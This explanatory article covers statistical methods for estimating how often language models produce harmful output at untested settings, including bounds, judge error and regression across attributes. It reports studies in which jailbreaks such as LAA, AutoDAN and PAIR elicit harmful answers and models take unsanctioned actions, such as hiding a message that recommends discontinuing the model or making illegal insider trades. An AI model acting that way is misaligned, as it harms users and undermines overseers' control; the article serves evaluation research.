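# Estimating the risk of harm at settings that were never tested

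## What does it mean to estimate risk at a setting nobody tested?

A language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, produces text in reply to a prompt. A safety evaluation measures how often the model produces harmful text under conditions that a tester has chosen. The tester writes prompts, runs the model on them and counts the harmful replies. AI companies publish these counts when they release a model, and regulators have started to rely on them.

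The public then uses the model under conditions that the tester never tried. People write in other languages, connect other tools, give other reasons for the same request, or ask a thousand times where the tester asked once. No counts exist for these conditions, so somebody has to estimate the risk from the counts the tester did collect. Most of the statistical methods for this come from older fields, such as drug trials and reliability engineering, where people have long had to reason about failures they had not yet seen.

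Here, a *setting* specifies all the conditions of a test. These are the prompt's *attributes* (the features a tester can vary, such as the language or the severity of the request), the model's configuration, and the number of attempts.

### The harm rate and how testers measure it

The *harm rate* r(x) at a setting x is the probability that a judge labels an output harmful when the model produces it at x. It is a probability because a language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can get a refusal the first time and a full answer the second. To measure r(x), a tester holds x fixed, samples n outputs, has the judge label each one, and divides the number of harmful outputs, k, by n. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, set up the problem this way for each prompt and treat k as a binomial count, like the number of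 heads in n tosses of a biased coin.

Testing one output per prompt can miss harmful answers that are rare. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, 313 plainly harmful requests. When the model answered each request once with randomness off, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with randomness on, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. Turning on randomness also changes the setting, but the share kept rising with more samples, so much of the gap comes from requests whose chance of a harmful answer is small but not zero.

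The judge is usually another language model working from written instructions, and its mistakes go straight into the result. Suppose it catches a share s of the harmful outputs and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones. The tester then measures

s·r + f·(1 − r)

instead of r. With a true rate of 0.1%, s = 90% and f = 1%, the measured rate is about 1.1%, eleven times too high, and nearly all of it is the judge's error. A judge that misses things is worse, because its errors make the model look safe. Medicine has the same problem: *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who pool clinical studies, tells them to ask of any study that reports no side effects how thoroughly the investigators looked.

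So r(x) isn't a property of the model alone. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a security company's research lab, Kaur (2026) makes the general point that changing how the harm is elicited, the scoring rule, the threat model or the sampling changes the number, even though the model stays the same.

### What a clean test leaves open

Even with a perfect judge, k/n differs from r(x) by some sampling error, with a standard error of √(r(1 − r)/n). If 10 of 100 outputs are harmful, the estimate is 10%, the standard error is 3 percentage points, and a rough 95% interval runs from 4% to 16%.

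This formula breaks down in the case that safety testers see most often and like best. If none of the 100 outputs is harmful, the estimate is zero and so is the standard error, as if the tester now knew for certain that the model never does harm at this setting. The remedy is to ask how high the harm rate could be before a clean result became implausible. If the rate is r and the outputs are independent, all n come out harmless with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. Set that equal to 5% and solve:

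r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, and Kaur traces the underlying bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For n = 100 the exact limit is 2.95%, so a hundred harmless outputs in a row are compatible, at the usual 95% standard, with a model that produces harmful outputs almost three times in every hundred. Getting the limit below 1% takes 299 harmless outputs in a row, and getting it below one in a million takes about three million.

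Some papers prefer a slightly more cautious figure. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact binomial interval that splits the 5% allowance between its two ends. For 0 out of 100, the interval runs from zero to 3.6%. Because the lower end is zero, the interval doesn't show whether the harm is possible at all.

A test of a given size that finds no harmful outputs is weaker evidence of safety when the harm is rarer. The public benchmark AdvBench has 520 harmful prompts. A model that does harm once in 1,000 outputs has a 59% chance of producing no harmful outputs on a test of that size, and a model with half that harm rate has a 77% chance. Kaur puts the ratio of these two chances at 0.77, where 1 would mean the result gave no evidence for one rate over the other. The same result is good evidence against a harm rate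 of 1%, which would produce it only about once in 190 tests.

### Four kinds of unmeasured setting

All of this concerns a setting that somebody tested. To see how untested settings differ, suppose a tester runs a chatbot on English prompts at temperatures 0.2, 0.6 and 1 (temperature controls how much randomness goes into the output), and on Swahili prompts at temperature 0.2 only, with one attempt per request.

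| Untested setting | What is new about it | Type of estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English, temperature 0.8 | a value between tested values | interpolation |
| English, temperature 1.5 | a value beyond the tested range | extrapolation |
| English, temperature 1, 1,000 attempts | a larger number of attempts | extrapolation |
| Swahili, temperature 1 | a new combination of tested values | extrapolation here, interpolation in other cases |

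The last row, Swahili at temperature 1, is extrapolation even though the tester has tried each separately. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) gives the usual geometric definition, in which a prediction is interpolation if the new point lies in the convex hull of the measured points and extrapolation if it does not. On a flat sheet of paper, the convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. If language is on one axis, with English at 0 and Swahili at 1, and temperature is on the other, the four tested settings span a triangle, and Swahili at temperature 1 lies outside it.

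In a second example, the tester varies the severity of the request, graded 1, 3 or 5, instead of language. The tester runs grades 1 and 5 at temperatures 0.2 and 1, but grade 3 only at 0.2. Grade 3 at temperature 1 is again a new combination of tested values, but it is halfway between two measured settings, grades 1 and 5 at temperature 1, so estimating it is interpolation.

Unlike severity, attributes such as the language, the presence of a threat, or the wording of an instruction have no order. Every combination of these attributes is a corner of the space, and no corner lies inside the hull of the others. If a test varies only such attributes, every untested combination is therefore, strictly speaking, an extrapolation. Adding more attributes makes the problem worse. According to *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, with many dimensions and a realistic amount of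 data, a new point almost never falls inside the hull of the data.

Calling a prediction "extrapolation" is a poor warning because the label fits nearly every prediction and gives little indication of the size of the error. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that predictions outside the hull are generally harder, but one just outside it, close to measured points, can be better than one inside it where measurements are sparse. The main concern with a new combination is an *interaction*, where the effect of one attribute depends on the value of another. If raising the temperature has the same effect on the harm rate in both languages, the tester can work out the Swahili figure from the other four. That won't work if the model reliably refuses in Swahili at low temperature but mostly stops refusing at high temperature, and the four measurements wouldn't reveal that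 change.

Small uncertainties about the harm rate matter more as the number of attempts grows. The 100 clean outputs are consistent with a true rate of zero, 0.1%, or the 3% limit. At zero, a user never gets a harmful answer. At 0.1%, a user who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one, and at 3% the user is practically certain to. More users bring new wordings as well as more attempts, and Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request without adversarial intent can change its harm rate by several orders of magnitude.

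### Three things one might want to know

Suppose for a moment that the whole function r(x) were available. "How risky is this model?" would still have more than one answer.

The narrowest answer is r(x), the rate at a single setting x. This is the relevant figure when an operator knows exactly how it will deploy the model, say in one language with one fixed configuration.

The average over real use is a different quantity because it weights each setting by how often it occurs. Those frequencies make up the *usage distribution*. A tester cannot get this average by averaging over the benchmark's prompts. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of statistical guidance from the US standards institute, separates a model's score on a fixed set of test questions from its score on the wider population of similar questions, and shows that the second needs wider error bars. Even that wider population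 consists of questions like those in the benchmark, and real users may ask quite different ones.

One can also estimate the harm rate at the worst setting, the x at which r(x) is highest. This rate can be high even when the average is low. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 queries arrive at settings with a harm rate of 0.01%, and the remaining one arrives at a setting with a rate of 50%. The average is then 0.06%. A tester who misses the worst setting will estimate 0.01%, which is six times too low for the average and 5,000 times too low for the worst setting.

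Kher and colleagues saw a real case of this kind when they ran GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, repeatedly on 100 harmful prompts from the benchmark JailbreakBench. The model refused most of them more than 95% of the time. But they calculated a 90% probability that it refused at least one prompt less than 2% of the time. Anyone who found such a prompt would get an answer on almost every attempt.

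Whether the average or the worst-case risk matters depends on who picks the setting. Ordinary users mostly choose settings without looking for weak points, so the average over the usage distribution describes the harm they will encounter. An attacker searches for the worst setting and keeps using it, so the average understates the harm an attacker can cause.

The worst setting is the hardest of these to bound. The rule of three holds for one setting that the tester fixed in advance. Suppose a tester gets a clean result at each of 1,000 settings and wants to be 95% confident that the risk at *all* of them is below a common limit. The tester then has to divide the 5% allowance among the settings, which raises the limit from 3/n to about 10/n. With 100 outputs per setting, that is an increase from 3% to more than 9%. For an untested setting, sampling alone gives no upper limit, so any limit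 has to come from an assumption about how r(x) varies between settings.

### Why nobody can test everything

Measuring every setting might avoid such assumptions, but it could be very expensive because there can be millions of settings. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) is a study from the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing advanced AI. It varied twelve factors in simulated workplaces to see what makes models act against their users' wishes. The factors include whether the model faces replacement, whether a human will review its actions, and the date on which the scenario takes place. They have 2, 2, 3, 2, 2, 8, 5, 5, 6, 2, 8 and 8 possible values, which makes 7,372,800 combinations.

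The study collected 628,653 samples, a large number for the field, across 23 models and 11 environments. That averages about 2,500 samples for each of the 253 model-environment pairs, which would cover 0.03% of the full grid even if no sample repeated a combination.

The figure needs correcting because seven of the environments leave out one to three factors, and because some pairs got many more samples than others. Allowing for the smaller grids, the study covered at most about 0.06% of the combinations overall. The best-covered pair was Llama 3.3 70B in an environment where the model reviews transcripts from copies of itself for signs of cheating. It had 7,118 samples for 921,600 combinations, or at most 0.8%. Secondary details also varied, such as which of eight goals the model received, so the true shares are lower still.

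Most of the combinations the study covered will have had only one sample. With n = 1, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 95% on the harm rate, so one harmless output rules out almost nothing. GPT-5.2, playing an email assistant in a company, took the forbidden action in 0 of 1,007 samples in one environment. This gives an upper limit of 0.3%, but only for the average over the mixture of settings that Järviniemi and colleagues drew from. The result is also consistent with the model misbehaving every time at a handful of combinations.

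To bound the risk below 1% at every combination separately, a tester would need about 300 clean outputs at each, or 2.2 billion outputs for one model in one environment. That is about 3,500 times as many as the whole study collected, and it would cover only a temperature of 1.

Most of these combinations are quite likely near-duplicates. It probably makes no difference whether the scenario takes place in April or July 2025, or which of eight names the prompt gives to the tags around the model's reasoning. For the tag names, Järviniemi and colleagues did find very small effects. Dropping both factors cuts the full grid to 115,200 combinations, which at 300 outputs each still means 35 million outputs. But a tester who drops them is already estimating, because the evidence that tag names hardly matter comes from the few combinations that somebody ran, and the tester is assuming that it holds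 for all the rest.

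## How does the harm rate change when one setting changes?

Estimating the harm rate at an untested setting requires assuming that the rate changes in some regular way between settings. The simplest assumption is that it follows a straight line. If the rate is 2% at temperature 0 and 20% at temperature 1, it should be about 11% at temperature 0.5. Researchers have measured how the rate changes by varying one setting at a time and keeping the others fixed. They found that the pattern depends on the setting, and often just as much on the model.

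### Temperature

A language model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it computes a score z for every possible choice and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(z/T), where T is the temperature. Near T = 0 it almost always picks the top-scoring token, and at higher T it picks other tokens more often. If a model's most likely reply is a refusal, we would therefore expect harmful answers to become more common as T rises.

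The effect of temperature on the harm rate varies between models. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested seven models on a published scenario in which a model acting as a trader can make an illegal trade on inside information. Each model was tested at 11 temperatures between 0 and 1, with 300 runs at each. Qwen3 235B made the trade in 1.7% of runs at temperature 0 and in about 30% from 0.7 upwards, with more than half of that rise coming before 0.3. DeepSeek V3.1's rate rose from 5.3% at temperature 0 to 53.3% at 0.6, then fell. Mistral Small 3.2's rate stayed between 59% and 76%, and was slightly lower at higher temperatures. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B stayed at about zero throughout.

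The formula allows for a peak like DeepSeek's. Suppose that at some decisive point in the output, a refusal has a score of 1, a harmful answer has 0.5, and twenty irrelevant continuations have −1 each. The chance of the harmful answer is close to zero at very low temperatures, 12% at a temperature of 0.25, 21% at 0.5 and 14% at 1. It rises at first because the refusal loses probability, then falls as the irrelevant continuations become more likely. A real output involves hundreds of such choices, and DeepSeek's peak may have another cause, but a tester has no reason in principle to expect that a higher temperature can only increase the harm rate.

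The 5.3% rate at temperature 0 is odd because all 300 runs used the same prompt. A model that always picked the top-scoring token would have given the same output every time, so the rate would have been 0% or 100%. But the services that run these models don't produce exactly repeatable outputs, even at temperature 0. When Libert and colleagues repeated a batch of 300 runs six times, the rates differed by 3 to 10 percentage points, and lowering the temperature didn't reduce the spread. Chance alone would produce roughly that spread with 300 runs, so a small bump between neighbouring temperatures isn't evidence of a real difference.

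Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, varied both temperature and the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model. They tested Llama-2-7B, an old and small Meta model, on 50 harmful requests, using three published *jailbreaks* (methods for getting past a model's refusals) called LAA, AutoDAN and PAIR. With LAA and the default configuration, the model gave a harmful answer to 2% of the requests at temperature 0 and 20% at temperature 1. These rates correspond to only 1 and 10 requests, so the size of the increase is quite uncertain.

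Park and colleagues found that the effect of temperature depended on the system prompt. They used system prompts to give the model five personalities, such as conscientious or anxious. With the LAA attack, success rates under the five prompts ranged from 10% to 58% at temperature 0, and the differences shrank as the temperature rose. With AutoDAN, the rates were all between 16% and 18% at temperature 0 and spread apart as it rose. With PAIR, there was no clear trend.

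### Other generation settings

Temperature is only one of the settings that control how a model generates text. *SafeTune* (d'Aloisio, Williams and colleagues, 2026) used an automated search over temperature and four other settings to find configurations in which Qwen3.5 0.8B, a very small model, did less harm while its replies stayed on topic. Two of the four, top-p and top-k, limit which tokens the model may pick from, and a third caps the length of the reply. The fourth, the repetition penalty, makes tokens that have already appeared less likely when it is above 1 and more likely when it is below 1. The search also chose among three system prompts that asked for safe behaviour.

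The repetition penalty mattered more than any other option, including temperature, and it was always below 1 in the best configurations. But the experiment covered only two prompts, and with five replies per configuration, the measured harm rate could only change in steps of 20 percentage points. D'Aloisio and colleagues ranked the options by how much each one helped a statistical model predict the results. This ranking doesn't show how the harm rate changes between, for example, a penalty of 0.5 and a penalty of 1.

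The result may also be an artefact. The search scored relevance by comparing the reply with the prompt, so a reply that mostly repeated the user's words could have looked both harmless and relevant. If the effect is real, a tester who carefully varies temperature may be holding a more important setting fixed without noticing.

### Wording

Phrasings have no order, so a tester can only ask whether the harm rate for one phrasing is a reasonable estimate of the rate for the others.

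*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested five models at temperature 0 on 370 harmful requests from public benchmarks. Each model received every request in its standard English form and in four rewordings: an English paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of the two languages, and an indirect question.

On average, the rewordings had little effect on the rate of unsafe answers. Of the 20 comparisons between a rewording and the standard form, six were statistically significant, and five of those were decreases. The only significant increase was for GPT-4o mini, whose rate rose from 7.6% to 13.5% when the requests were in Chinese.

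Different requests got unsafe answers in different wordings, so the average rates understate how many requests can get one. If a request counts as unsafe when *any* of its five forms gets an unsafe answer, the totals are 1.3 to 2.3 times as high as for the standard form alone. (Zhou and colleagues give 2.2 as the upper end, but their figures for GPT-4o, 12.4% against 5.4%, make it 2.3.) Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest gap in percentage points. Three of the four rewordings cut its rate by about half, from 14.9% to between 6.5% and 7.8%, but the rewordings also drew unsafe answers to another 13% of the requests, which had all looked safe in the standard form.

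Asking five times instead of once would raise the count even if the wording made no difference, as long as the answers are partly random. To test for this, Zhou and colleagues also sent the *standard* form five times and counted the requests that looked safe at first but got an unsafe answer on a repeat. They found none in 370 for either of the two models they checked, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3. The repeats weren't simply copies, since 98% of DeepSeek-V3's differed in their text.

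The control's result of zero out of 370 puts the upper limit for chance at about 1%, while the rewordings had exposed another 9.2% of the requests for GPT-4o mini and 6.2% for DeepSeek-V3. So for these two models, the extra unsafe answers came from the wording. Without the control, the same data would have fitted the explanation that wording is irrelevant and the tester only needs more samples. The control doesn't cover the other three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it applies only at temperature 0. At higher temperatures, repeats do expose new harmful answers, as Angell and colleagues found when they asked the same questions 10,000 times.

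The five forms tended to agree. If they had been independent, the share of requests found unsafe in at least one form would have been between 26% and 58%, but it was between 12% and 28%. This correlation makes estimation possible, because a refusal in one wording is some evidence of a refusal in another. On average, testing one form found 53% of the unsafe requests found by testing all five, and testing three found 85%. These shares apply only to the five forms that Zhou and colleagues picked, and testing a sixth could easily find more unsafe requests.

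Wording can matter far more than this when the model has a task to carry out. Libert and colleagues reran the insider-trading scenario after changing details that had no bearing on the decision, such as the names of the company, the manager and the tools. Llama 3.3 70B never made the illegal trade under some company names and made it in 88.7% of runs under others. With 300 runs per version, chance can't explain a gap that large. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the names of the tags in their prompts hardly mattered, but that finding doesn't extend to company names for this model.

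The three models whose harm rate was zero at every temperature also had a rate of zero in 27,000 runs with changed details. This could be real robustness, but Libert and colleagues point out that the models may instead have learned in training to recognise this scenario, which is public. If so, the zero rate would be a good guide to further variants of the scenario but a poor guide to anything else.

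### Roles and subjects

A system prompt can also change the model's role, which changes the prompt's meaning as well as its wording. Park and colleagues tried their five personality prompts on seven open models with the three jailbreaks, all at temperature 0. Without a jailbreak, every model refused every request under every prompt. When a jailbreak was used, at least one personality raised the success rate in 18 of the 21 model-jailbreak pairs. The conscientious personality raised the rate for Llama-2-7B from 2% to 58% under LAA but made no difference under AutoDAN. An agreeable personality lowered the rate for Llama-3.1-8B from 54% to 2% under AutoDAN.

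They then had another model write ten paraphrases of each personality prompt and tested them on Llama-2-13B under LAA. The average rates for the paraphrases ranked the five personalities in the same order as the original prompts had, so some of the effect clearly comes from the prompt's meaning. But for all five, the original wording gave a rate 6 to 17 points lower than the average of its paraphrases, so testing only the original wordings would have underestimated the rate for every personality.

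The harm rate also changes with the subject of the request. *Unpredictable Safety* (Bugaud, 2026) tested five open models on seven kinds of wrongdoing, with 20 scenarios for each. The models gave substantive help in 14.7% of cases involving human trafficking and 85.7% of cases involving the design of surveillance systems. Rates varied widely even within a narrower label like "labour abuses". The models never helped to exploit migrant workers, but they helped to monitor employees in 84.4% of cases. Bugaud picked the seven subjects partly because the law treats them so differently, so a random set of subjects would probably show a smaller range.

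Five commercial models, which Bugaud accessed through a coding product, helped much less often. Scientific fraud and surveillance again had the highest average rates, at 16.4% and 9.4%. The ranking of subjects may carry over from one model to another better than the rates do. If so, it would help a tester choose which subjects to test but not estimate how much harm to expect.

### Severity

Situations can be ranked by severity, but not by subject, so one can test whether behaviour changes steadily as severity increases. Libert and colleagues built three simulated jobs for nine newer models. In the first, the model decides whether to intervene in a chemical leak before the lawyers have approved the intervention. In the second, it decides whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. In the third, it decides whether to give a bank customer details of the bank's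 data policy or only a link. Each job had five levels of severity. For the elderly customer, for example, the extra cost ranged from a trivial fee to half of a monthly pension. The researchers combined each level with five paraphrases and ran every combination 100 times at temperature 0.7.

They recorded how often the model took the action. This isn't quite a harm rate, because they designed the dilemmas so that a reasonable person could choose either option. The most expensive upsell comes closest to a clear harm.

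The score for whether a model's behaviour reversed direction uses the harm rate at each level, averaged over the five paraphrases. The net change is the distance between the rates at level 1 and level 5, and the total movement is the sum of the changes between neighbouring levels, regardless of direction. The score is the net change divided by the total movement, after a correction for sampling noise. A model that never reverses scores 1. If a model acts in 90%, 60%, 30%, 10% and then 30% of runs, its net change is 60 points and its total movement is 100, so it scores 0.6 before the correction.

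Reversals were uncommon. Of the 27 pairs of model and job, 22 scored at least 0.9. Every model scored 1 in the chemical leak, and the models that weren't already intervening nearly every time intervened more often as the danger grew. One of the five lower scores came from GPT-5.4, which recommended the expensive plan less and less often up to level 4, then more often at level 5, where the cost to the customer was highest.

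A high score is less reassuring than it sounds, because a model whose rate doesn't change at all also gets a 1, and many of the curves for the bank were nearly flat. The score also doesn't distinguish a gradual change from a sudden one. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the expensive plan in 96% of runs at level 1 and in 2% at level 5. The rate fell 94 points over four steps, so it fell by at least 23.5 points in one of them, and possibly by much more.

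Averaging over paraphrases can also make abrupt changes look gradual. If each of five wordings made a model switch suddenly from "always" to "never", but at a different level, the average would fall in steps of 20 points, though no single wording would behave that way. Something like this is plausible here because, for eight of the nine models, the rates for different paraphrases at the same level were more than 50 points apart in at least one job. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap reached 99 points. The smooth curve can be used to estimate the average over many users' wordings, but it could be far off for an operator with one fixed prompt.

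### Halfway between two words

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called an *embedding*. Researchers can blend two embeddings in any proportion, so they can give the model an input halfway between "apples" and "bananas", which users can't type. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) fed such blends to six open models. They used 50 pairs of objects and 200 yes/no questions, and went from one object to the other in 40 steps.

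Marro and colleagues asked Llama 3 about a blend of apples and bananas. As the blend shifted from apples to bananas, the model's answer to whether it was red moved smoothly from "yes" to "no", while its answer to whether it was a fruit stayed "yes". These results are what one would hope for from interpolation. But when they asked for the most common colour, "green" appeared between the red and yellow ends in Llama 3, Gemma 1, Mistral and, to some extent, Gemma 2.

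The questions were harmless, and real users never send blended words, so the experiment is not direct evidence about any harm rate. But it does show that a model's answers can change gradually along a path and still include one in the middle that you wouldn't have guessed from the two ends. If that answer were harmful, tests at both ends could miss it.

### Three shapes and a straight line

Between two measured settings a and b, a straight line predicts the harm rate at x as

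r(a) + (r(b) − r(a)) · (x − a)/(b − a)

The error in a straight-line estimate depends on the shape of the real curve. In a smooth curve, the rate moves gradually and in one direction, as it did for Qwen3 235B when the temperature rose. A line from its rate at temperature 0 to its rate at temperature 1 gives about 10% at 0.3, where the measured rate was at least 16%. The line is too low when a curve climbs quickly and then levels off, and too high when a curve starts slowly and then speeds up. More measurements reliably help, because the error is at most C·h²/8, where h is the distance between the measured settings and C is the largest magnitude of the curve's second derivative between them (a measure of how sharply it bends). Halving the distance cuts the largest possible error to a quarter.

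If the rate jumps instead, the line can be wrong by almost the full height of the jump. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the expensive plan, the line predicts 49% at level 3. If the whole drop happened in one jump, the true rate there would be either 96% or 2%, and the line would be 47 points off either way. An extra measurement narrows down where the jump is, but the line is still just as wrong right beside it. If the rate only ever moves in one direction, it can't exceed the higher of the two measured rates anywhere between them, so a cautious tester can use that higher rate, with an allowance for sampling error, as an upper limit for the settings in between.

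If the curve is non-monotonic, meaning it changes direction, the harm rate between two tested settings can be higher or lower than at both of them. DeepSeek V3.1's rate peaked at 53.3% at temperature 0.6. Its rate at temperature 1 was below that peak, so a straight line from temperature 0 to temperature 1 predicts less than 34.1% at 0.6, which is more than 19 points too low. Measuring at 0.6 would have revealed the peak, but a tester with results only from 0 and 1 has no reason to pick 0.6 over any other temperature.

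## Can regression predict combinations of attributes that were never tested?

Most of the experiments described so far changed one thing at a time, but real situations usually differ from the tested ones in several ways at once. For example, a tester may have threatened the model with replacement in one scenario and given it a goal to pursue in another, but never done both together. The harm rate for the untested combination is usually estimated by regression, which uses the tests to work out how much each attribute changes the rate, then adds up the changes. This works only if each attribute changes the rate by the same amount whether or not the others are present, and the tests behind the regression often can't show whether that is true.

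### A missing combination

Suppose the harm rate is 1% with neither attribute, 4% with the threat alone and 5% with the goal alone. There are at least three simple ways to predict the rate with both.

| Rule | Calculation | Predicted rate with both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add the rates | 1% + 3 points + 4 points | 8% |
| Multiply the rates | 1% × 4 × 5 | 20% |
| Add the log-odds | −4.60 + 1.42 + 1.65 = −1.53 | 18% |

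The last rule uses the odds of harm, r/(1 − r), so that a rate of 1% becomes odds of 1 to 99. The threat raises the odds from 1/99 to 4/96, which multiplies them by 4.1, and the goal multiplies them by 5.2. Applying both gives odds of 0.217, or a rate of 0.217/1.217 = 17.8%. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the same calculation is a sum:

log(r/(1 − r)) = b + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂

x₁ is 1 if the threat is present and 0 if it isn't, and x₂ is defined the same way for the goal. This is an *additive logistic regression*. It is popular partly because its predictions always stay between 0% and 100%. If the three measured rates had been 10%, 40% and 50%, multiplying would have given 200%, while adding log-odds gives 86%. But attributes may not combine this way in language models.

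The goal and the threat may interact. Suppose a threat has a much larger effect on a model that has a goal, so that having both multiplies the odds by another factor of four. The true rate is then about 46%. To allow for this, the regression needs one more term, d·x₁x₂, where d is the logarithm of 4.

The three measured rates contain no information about d. The product x₁x₂ is zero whenever either attribute is absent, so the extra term disappears at all three tested settings, and every value of d fits the data equally well. The additive regression sets d to zero by assumption. Whether the attributes interact also depends on the scale. If the true rate were 8%, their effects would add exactly on the rate scale but would interact on the log-odds scale, with odds 60% lower than the regression predicts.

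More data from the same three settings makes the tester more confident in the wrong answer. With 1,000 outputs at each setting, the 95% interval around the 18% prediction runs from 9% to 32%. With 10,000 at each, it runs from 15% to 22%. The true rate of 46% is outside both intervals. This is *model-form error*, which comes from the shape of the equation and not from a shortage of samples. Testing 30 outputs at the missing combination would usually be enough to notice it, since about 14 would be harmful instead of the predicted 5 or so.

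The prediction is also hard to pin down when the model rarely does harm with neither attribute, which is the normal case. By the rule of three, 100 harmless outputs at that setting are consistent with a true rate from zero to 3%. If the rate is 3%, the additive prediction for both attributes together is 7%. If it is 0.1%, the prediction is 69%. The prediction rises as the starting rate falls because each attribute must then have multiplied the odds by more to reach 4% and 5%. So even if the attributes don't interact, finding no harm at the mildest setting can leave the estimate for the worst one almost completely uncertain.

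### Twelve factors at once

Järviniemi and colleagues used additive logistic regression on a much larger scale in their study of what leads models to take "unsanctioned" actions, meaning actions against people's wishes. In one environment, the model chooses which workplace messages a chief executive will see, and it can suppress a message that recommends discontinuing the model.

They picked the value of each of the twelve factors at random, independently of the others, for every sample. Without that independence, threats might have appeared mostly in scenarios that also gave the model a goal, and the regression couldn't have separated their effects. A language model, GPT-5, judged whether each output contained the unsanctioned action.

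The regression has the same form as the one above, but with twelve terms instead of two. Järviniemi and colleagues fitted it by Bayesian methods, which start from an assumption about the likely size of each effect and update it with the data. They initially assumed that any one value of a factor probably multiplies or divides the odds by less than seven. They report an average and a 95% interval for each effect.

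The additive assumption greatly reduces the testing needed, because predicting all of the roughly 7.4 million combinations then requires estimating only 42 numbers. These are a starting level and, for each factor, one number for every value beyond the first. Allowing every pair of factors to interact would add another 734 numbers, and allowing interactions among three or more would add far more.

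The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, making that goal conflict with what people wanted, telling the model not to do things people would disapprove of, and giving it instructions about acting independently. Whether the action would achieve anything made little difference. When Järviniemi and colleagues fitted a separate regression to each of the 253 pairs of model and environment, the large effects of a goal and of a goal conflict went in the expected direction 92% of the time.

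The main question was whether the models behave strategically. Six of the factors, such as threats and oversight, should matter to a model pursuing its own ends, and the other six, such as the date, should not. The strategic factors accounted for slightly over half of what the regression could explain. For most models the share was between 30% and 70%, with no clear trend by capability. These figures cover only 17 of the 23 models, because the data on the other six were so thin that the results mostly reflected the starting assumptions. The lack of misbehavior was part of the difficulty, because a regression can't estimate what raises a rate that is always zero. GPT-5, for instance, took no unsanctioned action in ten of the eleven environments.

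Much of the evidence that more capable models are more sensitive to goal conflict came from a single environment. The model drafts emails for a manager who wants to object to a purchase of computer chips, and the unsanctioned action is failing to send the objection. Without a goal conflict, the three Claude 4.5 models practically never failed to send it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed in 53% of all runs, and about three-quarters of runs included a conflict, so its failure rate with a conflict must have been about 71%. In many of these failures, the model was asking the manager to confirm first, which isn't really sabotage. When Järviniemi and colleagues left out this environment and three others in which the action could have an innocent explanation, the effects of goals and goal conflict shrank greatly for the more capable half of the models.

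The effect of goal conflict therefore depends on the environment, so the two factors interact. For their pooled results, the researchers gave each model-environment pair its own starting level but assumed that a factor has the same effect in every pair. A tester who applied the pooled effect to a twelfth environment could get a badly wrong answer, and the interval around the effect wouldn't reflect that possible error.

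They made one small check for interactions between the factors themselves, testing whether the success of the action mattered more when the model had a goal, no oversight, or particular instructions about how to reason. They found no significant interactions. They didn't look further because estimates of interactions are less precise, many interactions would average out across models and environments, and interactions are probably smaller than main effects. These are fair reasons when describing average effects, but they don't help someone who wants the harm rate at one particular combination, where nothing averages out.

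A side experiment gives a better indication of how well the additive assumption held. For a few pairs of model and environment, Järviniemi and colleagues took a random subset of the combinations they had run once and ran each 29 more times. Thirty runs give a rough rate for each combination without relying on the regression, so they could see how much of the real variation the regression had captured. A score of 0% would mean the regression did no better than the overall average, and 100% would mean it gave the exact rate for every combination.

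The regression scored about half on average, but only when it included details specific to each environment, such as whether a security alert sounded theatrical. With only the twelve factors, it often scored much lower. The scores are rough, since one came out above 100%. The shortfall probably comes partly from interactions and partly from details that the regression left out. In one case, the researchers attribute it to a random choice of which documents the model had to review.

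The side experiment is also an easier test than predicting new combinations, because the regression had already been fitted to the combinations it was checked on. Järviniemi and colleagues don't report any predictions for combinations left out of the fit. They also deliberately sampled the provocative values more often, which left some parts of the grid with almost no data. In environments that varied all the factors, only about one sample in 3,900 had no goal, no conflict, no threat, human oversight and an action that wouldn't work. Each pair of model and environment had about 2,500 samples on average, so any estimate for this combination comes almost entirely from adding up effects measured at other combinations.

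### Tuning a scenario until it misbehaves

Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour in the first versions of their environments. They had to change the environments until such behaviour appeared, in some cases trying around a dozen modifications. They warn that this can invalidate the analysis that follows, a problem known as *circular analysis*.

Suppose a tester writes 20 versions of a scenario that includes a threat, and the true harm rate in every version is 5%, with or without the threat. The tester runs each version 20 times. There is a 79% chance that at least one version produces three or more harmful outputs, which is a measured rate of 15% or more. The tester keeps that version, deletes the threat, runs it again and gets about 5%. The threat appears to have tripled the harm rate only because the tester chose the version for its high first result.

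The tester could catch this mistake by running the winning version again before deleting the threat. More runs would not remove a second form of the problem, which is that the search also favours wordings that happen to trigger harmful behaviour *in combination with the threat*. Deleting the threat breaks that combination, so the rate really does fall, but the same threat might do very little in most other scenarios. A tester who applies the measured effect to those scenarios will overestimate how much a threat raises the rate and how much safer the model becomes without one.

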